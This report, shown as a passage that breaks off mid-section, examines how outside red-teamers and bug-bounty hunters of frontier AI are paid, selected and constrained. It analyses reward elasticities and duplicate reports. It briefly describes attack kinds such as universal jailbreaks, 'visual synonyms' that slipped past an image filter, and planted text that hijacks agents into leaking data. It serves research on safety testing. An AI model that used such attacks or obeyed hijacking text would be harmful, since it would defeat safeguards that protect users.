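# Paying for and protecting independent outside testers of frontier AI

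## Who tests frontier AI from outside, and on what terms

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, red-team their models using both their own staff and external testers, who don't work for the developer. The terms external testers work under vary widely, and they affect both what testers find and how far anyone should trust a report that they found nothing.

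In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They found that most red-teaming exercises follow the same four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model or test its successors. Testers mostly provoke this behaviour by writing prompts and adapting them to the model's replies. Members of the public usually get access to a model only after it has been built, so they can report its faults but have little say in its design.

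### Why developers use outsiders

A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, but they lack range. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025), a doctoral student at MIT, said that about a billion users speak tens of languages that no company's testing team is likely to cover fluently. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, add that in-house testers may know too much about the system to test it blind, and tend to look for the harms the developer has already named.

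Opening testing to outsiders also brings in more people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 active participants attacked a prototype filter, all trying to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions. A company would struggle to justify employing that many people to attack one filter.

Credibility depends on the testers' terms far more than expertise or scale does. A dangerous flaw is real even if the developer paid someone to find it, but a contractor's report that a model seems safe is useful only if readers believe it.

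OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a campaign runs. Staff first decide which risks matter and whom to recruit. They favoured natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. They then choose which version of the model to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, though the findings may be obsolete by release, while testing a later version shows whether the safeguards hold. Testers receive instructions, an interface and a format for their notes, which typically include the prompt, the output, the type of harm and a severity rating with reasons. Afterwards, staff compare the findings with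 company policy and turn useful prompts into automated tests, which cost much less to repeat.

The method has caught problems such as GPT-4o sometimes imitating the user's own voice. Testers of DALL-E got sexual images past its defences with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the banned subject, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that campaigns are expensive and that disturbing material can harm the people who work with it. They add that early access gives testers with research or business interests a head start on their rivals, which makes it a form of compensation.

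### The routes into the work

The most direct route to outside testing is a contract. OpenAI (2025) described its Red Teaming Network as a community of individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations. The company also hires experts for narrower questions. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a panel that tried biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful, and scored how much the answers would help a novice.

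A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public one for safety problems in March 2026. It covers problems such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) had closed its unpaid disclosure programme by May 2026 and now directs people who find flaws to a paid bounty on HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

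Developers mostly use private bounties to find jailbreaks, and admit only people they have invited or approved. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may tell others. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt or method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five such questions, and its NDA covered every prompt, answer and finding. Private programmes can offer better access in return. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack safeguards the company had not yet released.

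Prize contests set everyone the same target for a limited time. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one contest drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, so most entrants presumably earned nothing. In autumn 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST held a similar exercise, open to any adult resident of the United States. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. The organisers picked the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers, so an open contest can also be a way to recruit testers.

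Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models with salaried staff. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed both among the groups that tested early versions of its o3 model. It also listed the American and British government institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the British institute's own red team found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in GPT-5.5.

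The last group of outside testers is users, journalists and academics who probe public products on their own initiative. Longpre observed that they tended to tell no one because they did not know where to report a flaw, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media before somebody else could claim it. There are now more official channels, but they are still not easy to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers did not know the developers' channels existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, though nine allowed some form of public disclosure.

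| Route | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | The developer | The developer | Often unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The developer reviews and approves |
| Public bounty | Testers put themselves forward | The developer, for valid reports | Mostly released products | The programme's rules, which the developer writes |
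| Private bounty | The developer, by invitation or application | The developer, for successful attacks | Released models, sometimes unreleased safeguards | The developer, through an NDA |
| Prize contest | Anyone eligible can enter | The organiser, if there are prizes | A target set up for the contest | The organiser, for the overall results |
| Evaluation organisation | The organisation hires staff; the developer decides whom to admit | Outside funders, the developer or both | Often unreleased models, sometimes internal information | The organisation writes; the developer usually clears confidential material |
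| Government institute | The government hires staff; the developer agrees to take part | Taxpayers | Often unreleased models | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Testing without being asked | The testers themselves | Nobody | Released products | The tester, at some legal risk |

### First, second and third parties

Writers on AI testing often sort it by the tester's relation to the developer. In first-party testing, a company tests its own model; in second-party testing, outsiders test it by arrangement with the company; and in third-party testing, outsiders test it independently. Longpre gives OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and the UK institute as examples of second parties, and puts unaffiliated users and researchers towards the third-party end of the range. Although one of these second parties is a paid contractor and the other is a government body, both count as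 second parties more because the developer invited them than because of any payment.

Companies use these terms more loosely. OpenAI calls the organisations it works with "third party assessors", but they sign NDAs, and OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models and reviews and approves what they publish. It calls the assessor "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it has released. These assessors are second parties on Longpre's scale, so a "third party" label on a report doesn't reliably show that its writers were independent.

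A paid contractor is external in that it is not on the developer's staff, but the developer still decides whether to hire it again. OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on an assessment's results. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but the contractor still wants to keep a customer. The pressure can also affect the choice of method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays a concern that conditions set by developers favour fast, quantitative tests over slower investigations of how people use a system.

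*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a stricter test of independence. Evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no pay that depends on the outcome. They should also keep full editorial control over what a published report says, including findings the developer dislikes. OpenAI's published 2025 terms meet the condition on pay but not the one on editorial control. Many experts on frontier AI also hold equity in a frontier company, which further complicates independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

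### Four things every tester needs

Every outside tester needs money, access to a model, legal permission to attack it and freedom to publish. The money pays for the tester's time and for running the model, which can be expensive. Testers need legal permission because probing for dangerous behaviour can breach a product's terms of use. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules.

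In its biology bounty, OpenAI selects the testers, admits them to the platform, authorises the attack, judges the result, pays for it and requires everyone to keep silent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this is the general condition of the field, with frontier companies largely controlling what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what reaches the public and how people interpret the results. These researchers work in independent evaluation and so have a stake in the argument, but developers' published terms largely support it.

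There are decent reasons for some of this control. A working jailbreak is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets. But a developer can just as easily use the same powers to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason it has.

An outside tester can have pay, access, permission or the freedom to publish without having the other three. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but funding does not give a tester access to a company's internal systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose, while METR wrote the public text. Someone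 who tests uninvited is free to publish but has no pay, no special access and perhaps no permission.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access for an embedded assessment whose results METR will publish. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors, though the law does not specify who approves the auditors.

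### From report to payment

A bounty starts with a published scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. A researcher looks for a flaw within that scope, works out how to reproduce it and files a report. Report forms vary widely. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers told Longpre's team that they need the model's version, the product through which the tester reached it and the tester's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

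Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by validity, novelty and severity. At OpenAI the safety and security teams share this work and may pass a report from one programme to the other. They reject reports that are out of scope or that they cannot reproduce. Even a correct report usually earns nothing if somebody else has already reported the same flaw. If the company accepts a report, it sets a reward according to severity, pays it and works on a fix. The researcher is unpaid until then, so the company pays nothing for a month of work that produces no accepted report. A retainer, which is a fixed payment for a tester's time, shifts that risk to the company.

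Software companies have offered the same bargain on a large scale for decades, often through the same platforms. Longpre notes that Google alone paid researchers about $12 million in 2024. Economists and security researchers have had time to study who takes part, what they find and when they give up, while AI safety bounties are only a few years old. Software bounties therefore provide the best long-run evidence available, but two differences limit how far it applies to AI.

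### Where AI flaws differ from software bugs

An ordinary software bug, once understood, usually appears whenever the same conditions recur, but a language model's output varies from run to run, so a prompt that works once may fail on the next try. To account for this, OpenAI requires an attack that plants text to hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. If an attack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who tries it twice has a 25% chance of seeing it fail both times and may reject a valid report.

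A threshold also leaves out attacks that matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works one time in 20 falls far below OpenAI's threshold, but someone who can try it 50 times has a 92% chance of success. OpenAI has advised evaluators to consider the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous when attempts are cheap. Results also depend on how much effort goes into a test. When the UK institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Two careful testers with different budgets could therefore disagree about how serious the same flaw is.

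The other difference is that many AI flaws have no single fix. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct the faulty lines and close the report. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, and the developer can only retrain the model or add filters, neither of which guarantees that a reworded version will fail. OpenAI's public bounty reflects this by excluding jailbreaks and considering other flaws outside its listed categories only if they offer a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The problems most like software bugs are thus open to public testers, while many others go to selected testers under NDA.

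Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder must notify each company separately. No single company then has a reason to pay what the discovery is worth to all of them, and each must decide for itself whether a reworded attack counts as a new flaw.

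## How reward levels change what researchers find

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company gets more from its bug bounty by raising rewards, because companies seldom publish the data and tend to change rewards, rules and scope together. The best evidence comes from Google, which roughly tripled its highest rewards in July 2024 after barely changing them since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares what researchers found before and after the increase. All six authors have Google affiliations and used the company's private records, so their data is unusually detailed but their results are hard for anyone else to check.

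### Google's 2024 increase

Google runs separate bounty programmes for different products. The increase applied to the main one, which covers its websites and online services, and to a cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for the main programme, arranged by the kind of flaw and the importance of the affected product. The top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The maximum for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser on the most sensitive sites rose from $7,500 to $20,000. Rewards for the lowest-priority products changed little or not at all. Google's reviewers set the actual payment, adjusting it for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

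Wang and colleagues collected 957 bugs that 487 researchers had found between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted bugs rather than reports because most reports never lead to one. They merged bugs that shared a cause and kept only those that reviewers had classified as vulnerabilities. They left out bugs from grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its top researchers. For comparison, they used another 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. A general surge in bug hunting should have appeared in those programmes too.

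In the main programme, the average rose from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, or about 37%. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5, with no statistically significant change in any type of bug. That looks like a success for the higher rewards, but a before-and-after average cannot separate a jump in July 2024 from a climb that had started earlier. The study therefore also fitted a line to the months on each side of the change:

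*Y* = α + β₀*T* + β₁*D* + β₂*DT* + ε

Here *Y* is the number of bugs in a month and *T* is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. *D* is 0 before the reward increase and 1 from July 2024 onwards, and ε is noise. The coefficient β₁ measures the sudden jump when rewards increased, and β₂ measures any change in the trend. For all bugs together, the estimated jump was about 10 a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so on this test the reward increase may have had no effect on the total.

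The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs. Google's reviewers label each bug's tier (how important the affected product is) and severity (how bad the attack is), and they can mark exceptionally good reports as "high merit". Top-tier bugs rose by three a month on average, and the line-fitting test estimated a sudden jump of 2.3, with a p-value of 0.028. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) The p-value for the jump was 0.067 for high-merit bugs and 0.418 for bugs of high or critical severity.

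A p-value of 0.028 is only modest evidence when it is the lowest of four. If the rewards had done nothing and the four tests were independent, at least one would fall below the 0.05 threshold about 19% of the time. Researchers did find more top-tier bugs after July 2024, and the raw increase is too large to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about one in eight million. But it is uncertain how much of the increase the rewards caused, and Wang and colleagues describe it only as the closest thing they have to causal evidence.

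They also reran the analysis without cloud bugs, in case publicity for the new cloud programme had attracted people. The total no longer rose, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. This check is imperfect because cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the main programme, and a large grant in December 2024 drew some of its best researchers away from their usual work. Still, it supports the view that the rewards changed what people looked for more than how much they found. The share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half, while the two tiers above them grew. Both established researchers and a few productive newcomers contributed to the growth at the top.

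### Working out the elasticity

Elasticity measures how strongly the number of bugs responds to pay. It is the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in the reward paid:

elasticity = [(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / *Y*₀] ÷ [(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₀]

*Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are bugs per month before and after the change, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the average payments per bug. An elasticity of 1 means that bugs increase in proportion to pay, and an elasticity below 1 means that they increase more slowly.

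For example, the number of high-merit bugs rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, an increase of 211%. Average pay for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017, an increase of 157%. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34.

| Bugs | Per month, before and after | Average pay, before and after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
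| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 → 3.3 | not given here | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

When elasticity is low, extra bugs are expensive, because the company also pays the higher price for bugs it would have received anyway. Multiplying bugs by average pay puts Google's monthly cost at about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each of the 13 extra bugs a month cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment. Dividing the same extra spending by the extra high-merit bugs alone gives about $16,800 each, much closer to the $13,017 Google was then paying for them.

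### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The top-tier elasticity estimate of 7.24 depends on very few bugs. The shares that Wang and colleagues report imply that researchers found about one top-tier bug every three months before rewards increased, or perhaps half a dozen in that whole period. Afterwards they found a little over three a month, a rise of roughly 900%. If they had found three more in the earlier period, the rise would have been under 600%. To estimate the uncertainty, Wang and colleagues drew 500 random samples from their list of bugs and recalculated the elasticity for each. The results varied enormously because there were so few early bugs.

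The high-merit interval runs from well below 1 to well above it, so it's unclear whether the number of those bugs grew faster or slower than pay. But the lowest plausible figure for the top tier, 2.20, is well above the highest for high-severity bugs, 0.58, so the difference between those two groups holds despite the uncertainty.

The calculation also uses average payments, which are an imperfect measure of reward levels because they depend on the mix of bugs as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, average pay rose 76% even though posted rewards stayed much the same. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme could likewise come from a change in what researchers submitted or in how reviewers judged it.

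Google also changed the headings of its reward table when it raised the amounts. The highest-reward column in the old table was for applications that could let an attacker take over a Google account. The new table refers to "Tier 0" domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers sorted bugs differently under the new headings, that could account for part of the top-tier jump, but it would not so easily explain the rise in high-merit reports.

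The effect may not have lasted. Top-tier and high-merit finds seemed to taper off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier bugs. Wang and colleagues ended the data for their main analysis at December 2024 because too much changed after that, including rewards at other companies and the spread of AI tools for finding bugs.

Those tools are the main reason not to apply the 2024 elasticities to 2026. The study covered people searching mostly by hand, who could take months to find a serious flaw. An AI agent can now search for familiar kinds of flaw in minutes, so the same reward may buy far more findings. The number of submissions can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to pay. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled in three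 weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI output. A company that had raised its rewards that month could easily have attributed the increase to the higher pay.

### What bounties pay now

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its rewards for reporting security flaws. Its programme began in 2023 with a maximum of $20,000, and OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a new maximum of $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. In November 2026 OpenAI changed the rest of the scale, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000. The maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses for report quality and loyalty can raise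 the total to $172,000.

Google concentrated its increase on the most valuable targets and barely raised its lowest rewards, whereas OpenAI's new scale also pays much more for medium-severity flaws. If Google's experience is a guide, that part of OpenAI's spending will turn up relatively few extra flaws per dollar. OpenAI could have other reasons for it, such as keeping researchers who would otherwise work on a competitor's products.

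ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid a record of more than $20 million to 562 people in the year to June 2026. Microsoft (2025) reports paying $17 million to 344 people the year before. Total spending rose by about 18%, but the average per person fell from roughly $49,400 to $35,600, probably in part because Microsoft began accepting reports of flaws in open-source and other outside software that its earlier rules excluded. It paid more than $800,000 for over 300 of these reports, or about $2,700 each.

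Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the number of people paid at 747, up 13%, so the average per person rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Around a fifth of the money came from major events. Google's live hacking events, where researchers work together on chosen products for a few days, are invitation-only, so newcomers can't compete for that part of the total.

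HackerOne also reports growth. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier and had accelerated in the third quarter. The figure is HackerOne's own, and the company has an interest in showing that its model still works. Total payouts may also have risen because researchers found more flaws, rather than because each flaw earned more. Sprague expects it to become harder to earn money from routine flaws as automated tools get better at finding them.

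### Few researchers earn the average

These averages don't show what a typical bounty hunter earns. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google's top researcher earned $811,000, about 35 times the average for everyone it paid. Microsoft's largest single award was $200,000, according to Abdullahi's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (2026), while the 2,531 eligible reports averaged about $7,900.

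The averages also leave out everyone who earned nothing. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's main programme never found a bug that counted. The 487 who did found about two each over two years, though a few found far more. At the average payment after the 2024 increase, one bug a year brings in about $4,200 before tax and expenses. That's decent money for a hobby, or for a flaw noticed while doing another job, but it isn't enough to live on in a rich country.

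The study suggests that these groups respond to money differently. People who come across bugs incidentally need a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further changes little. Professionals choose targets partly by how much each one pays. This would explain why the number of newcomers stayed flat in 2024 while valuable finds increased. It also means that companies compete for the small group of researchers they most want to attract.

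### AI safety flaws pay less

In 2023 OpenAI asked researchers not to send problems with its models' behaviour to its bounty at all. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 partly reverses that position. It accepts several kinds of problem:

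- text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent, making it do something harmful or leak private data;
- an agent that carries out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else likely to cause material harm;
- model output or other weaknesses that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason;
- ways around account suspensions, trust checks and controls on automated use.

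Besides jailbreaks, OpenAI excludes general breaches of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to be rude.

OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for a reward. An attack that works 45% of the time doesn't qualify, however much damage it could do. Google's security reviewers can instead reduce the reward for a flaw that is hard to exploit. A similar sliding scale at OpenAI would give testers a reason to report unreliable attacks, but it would also give OpenAI more borderline reports to check.

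The top reward is also much lower. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum of $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, for a high-severity, consistently reproducible problem submitted with clear recommendations for addressing it. Outsiders can often suggest how to close a gap in an account check, but recommending a specific fix for a model's behaviour is much harder without seeing its training data or internals.

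The published maximums at the three companies compare as follows:

| Company | What the reward covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Other critical security flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI | AI safety or abuse problem | $7,500 at the March 2026 launch |
| Microsoft | Flaw in endpoint or on-premises software | $250,000 |
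| Microsoft | Cloud flaw | $100,000 |
| Microsoft | Flaw in its AI assistant Copilot | $30,000 |
| Google | Critical flaw in a leading mobile app | $300,000, set in 2024 |
| Google | Flaw in the Chrome browser | $250,000, set in 2024 |
| Google | Flaw in its main web programme | $151,515, set in 2024 |

The Google figures come from Google (2025), and the Copilot figure comes from *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* (Endicott, 2026). Google's $151,515 figure presumably includes a bonus, since it is exactly 1.5 times the $101,010 in the company's reward table.

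Researchers can earn 13 times as much from OpenAI for reporting an exceptional security flaw as for its best safety reports, before bonuses. The line between the security and safety programmes isn't always obvious, since an attack that makes an agent leak a user's files has much the same result as an ordinary data breach. For a serious flaw, the maximum reward could differ at least fourfold depending on which programme OpenAI chooses.

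Google moved its AI bounty out of its abuse programme in 2025 and gave it separate rules with clearer scope and rewards. MediaPost reports that in the first year Google offered payments for AI flaws, it received about 150 reports and paid $55,000 in total, or less than $400 per report. In 2025 it paid about $890,000 for AI flaws, according to the German news site heise online, which is about 5% of its bounty spending. Google's invitation-only AI event in Tokyo that year produced just over 70 reports and $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. Its invitation-only cloud event in California produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report.

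The four winning teams in Anthropic's jailbreak contest won an average of $13,750 each, which is more than OpenAI's maximum safety reward. Averaged over all participants, the prize money was about $160 per person.

Lower rewards for AI flaws don't necessarily mean that companies undervalue them. A skilled tester might find a way to hijack an agent in an afternoon, whereas finding a chain of flaws that breaks out of a browser can take months, so pay per hour might be similar. Companies don't publish how long testers spend, so this can't be checked. But a professional who could do either kind of work still has a reason to choose ordinary security, where the published maximum rewards are higher.

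More people are reporting AI flaws anyway. Sprague told Zorz that the number of HackerOne programmes covering AI products had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%. Google added AI products to its abuse programme in 2025, and this brought in most of the programme's additional high-merit bugs. A company can therefore get good new reports by accepting more kinds of report, as well as by paying more for the kinds it already accepts.

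### When severity is hard to score

Outside researchers testing Google's products could look up beforehand which products were in the top tier and what each kind of flaw might earn there. They might still find nothing, but they knew roughly what a discovery would pay. Much AI safety work has no such price list. A tester who finds that a chatbot sometimes encourages a user's delusions can't easily predict whether a reviewer will call it severe, minor or out of scope.

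Uncertainty about whether a report will be accepted can cancel the effect of a higher reward. Suppose a tester could earn $5,000 in a month of other work, and thinks a month on a safety bounty has a 20% chance of producing an accepted report. A $7,500 reward is then worth $1,500 on average. Tripling it to $22,500 raises the average to $4,500, which is still less than the other work pays, so the tester takes the other work. If clearer rules raised the chance to 50%, the same tripling would raise the average from $3,750 to $11,250, making the bounty worthwhile. A tester who depends on the income would want an average above $5,000 to make up for the risk.

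Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which higher bonuses worked if people believed that more effort would improve their results. Their own findings only partly fit this. Reports of top-tier bugs, where the target is known in advance, responded most to the reward increase, and reports of high-severity bugs responded weakly. But reports of high-merit bugs responded strongly, even though merit, like severity, depends on a reviewer's judgement. Perhaps researchers could see how to write a better report even though they couldn't be sure how it would be rated.

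Problems with scoring severity would also make the effect of a higher reward harder to evaluate. If an AI company raised its pay and then recorded more severe flaws, testers might have found worse problems, or described similar problems more alarmingly. Reviewers might also have scored more generously because the company had announced that it wanted severe findings. Google faced some of this risk, but the importance of a web domain gives reviewers a fairly firm basis for scoring.

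Universal jailbreaks are easier to score than most AI flaws because the developer sets a fixed list of questions in advance. A higher reward for them should therefore attract more effort from people who can take part, much as Google's did. But developers mostly test for these jailbreaks in private programmes, and some of Google's gain came from skilled newcomers who could join without an invitation. If a private programme raises its reward without admitting more people, it can only get more work from its existing participants.

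Researchers may also be less likely to run out of jailbreaks than of software bugs. Once Google fixes a flaw in its code, researchers have to find a different one, and the late-2025 decline in top-tier bugs may be a sign that they were running out. A developer that blocks one jailbreak, however, may soon pay for a reworded version of it. High rewards could then keep attracting reports long after the developer has stopped learning anything new from them.

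OpenAI's November 2026 increase could help test some of this. If its safety rewards stay at their March level while its security rewards are much higher, the safety programme could serve as the comparison group, as the abuse and open-source programmes did for Google. OpenAI would need to publish monthly counts of accepted flaws in both programmes, by severity, starting well before the change. It would also need to record when reports moved between the programmes, because researchers now have a strong reason to describe a safety problem as a security flaw.

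## Duplicate and worthless reports

Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Someone who finds the same flaw a day later may have done just as much work but gets nothing, so the posted reward overstates what a tester can expect to earn. Companies also pay staff to read every report, including duplicates and reports of flaws that don't exist. AI tools made both problems worse in 2026 by helping people find real flaws and write convincing reports of imaginary ones.

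### The first-reporter rule

The Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of donated money that pays people who find flaws in open-source software, had a typical rule for duplicate reports. Its published policy let several people share credit in the public notice about a flaw, but only the first reporter could collect the bounty. The software's maintainers decided who was first. The 2021 policy did not include this condition, but the policy did by September 2023.

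Companies have good reasons for the rule. A second report of a flaw seldom leads to a second fix, and if every reporter earned the full reward, a finder could tell ten friends and have them all claim it. The rule also encourages people to report quickly, which helps security but can lower the quality of reports. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) lists repeated work and poorer reports among the drawbacks of having testers compete as individuals.

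Testers can also lose out when the company's own staff find a flaw first. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* defines a duplicate as a report of an issue that was "previously known or identified", which would cover a flaw that staff had found but not yet fixed. Outsiders normally can't see which flaws staff already know about.

### How common duplicates are

Good public counts of duplicate reports exist for two web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 years of security reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, and more than ten years on Firefox. Duplicates made up 15% of valid Chromium reports (3,905 of 25,358) and 21% of valid Firefox reports (1,262 of 6,066). The companies' own staff filed about half of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox ones, so these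 figures don't show how often outsiders went unpaid.

Slow repairs seem to increase duplicate reports. In Chromium, flaws in the stable releases that ordinary people use took an average of 81 days to fix, and someone else rediscovered 8.6% of them. Flaws in development releases took 12 days, and 4.3% were rediscovered. In Firefox, flaws in development releases took longer to fix than those in stable releases (103 days against 74), and more of them were rediscovered (12.4% against 9.3%). Four data points are too few to establish a cause, and Chromium's stable releases also had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases. But a flaw that stays open longer gives more people a chance to find it. AI developers could therefore see more duplicates than browser makers do, since they often have no quick fix for a jailbreak.

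Some writing about bug bounties gives a higher duplicate rate of 30–40%. Cuevas and colleagues mention this figure in passing in a study of a student hacking competition, but give no data of their own for it. The nearest citation is to a 2016 workshop paper by Zhao, Laszka and colleagues, which the research archive CPS-VO lists without an abstract. The figure may be right for some programmes, but the browser figures are a safer guide because Cuevas and colleagues don't say which programmes it describes or how anyone counted the duplicates.

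### How crowding reduces expected pay

A simple model shows why duplicates matter so much to testers. Suppose that *n* testers look for one flaw, that each finds it with probability *p*, and that the first to report it earns *R*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all of them are equally likely to be first, then

expected pay per tester = *R*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *n*

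On average there are *np* finds, and all but the first are duplicates, so

duplicates as a share of finds = 1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*)

The table uses invented but plausible numbers, a reward of $25,000 and a 10% chance that any one tester finds the flaw.

| Testers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Expected pay per tester | Duplicates as a share of finds | Developer's expected payment |
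|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2,500 | 0% | $2,500 |
| 5 | 41% | $2,050 | 18% | $10,200 |
| 10 | 65% | $1,630 | 35% | $16,300 |
| 20 | 88% | $1,100 | 56% | $22,000 |

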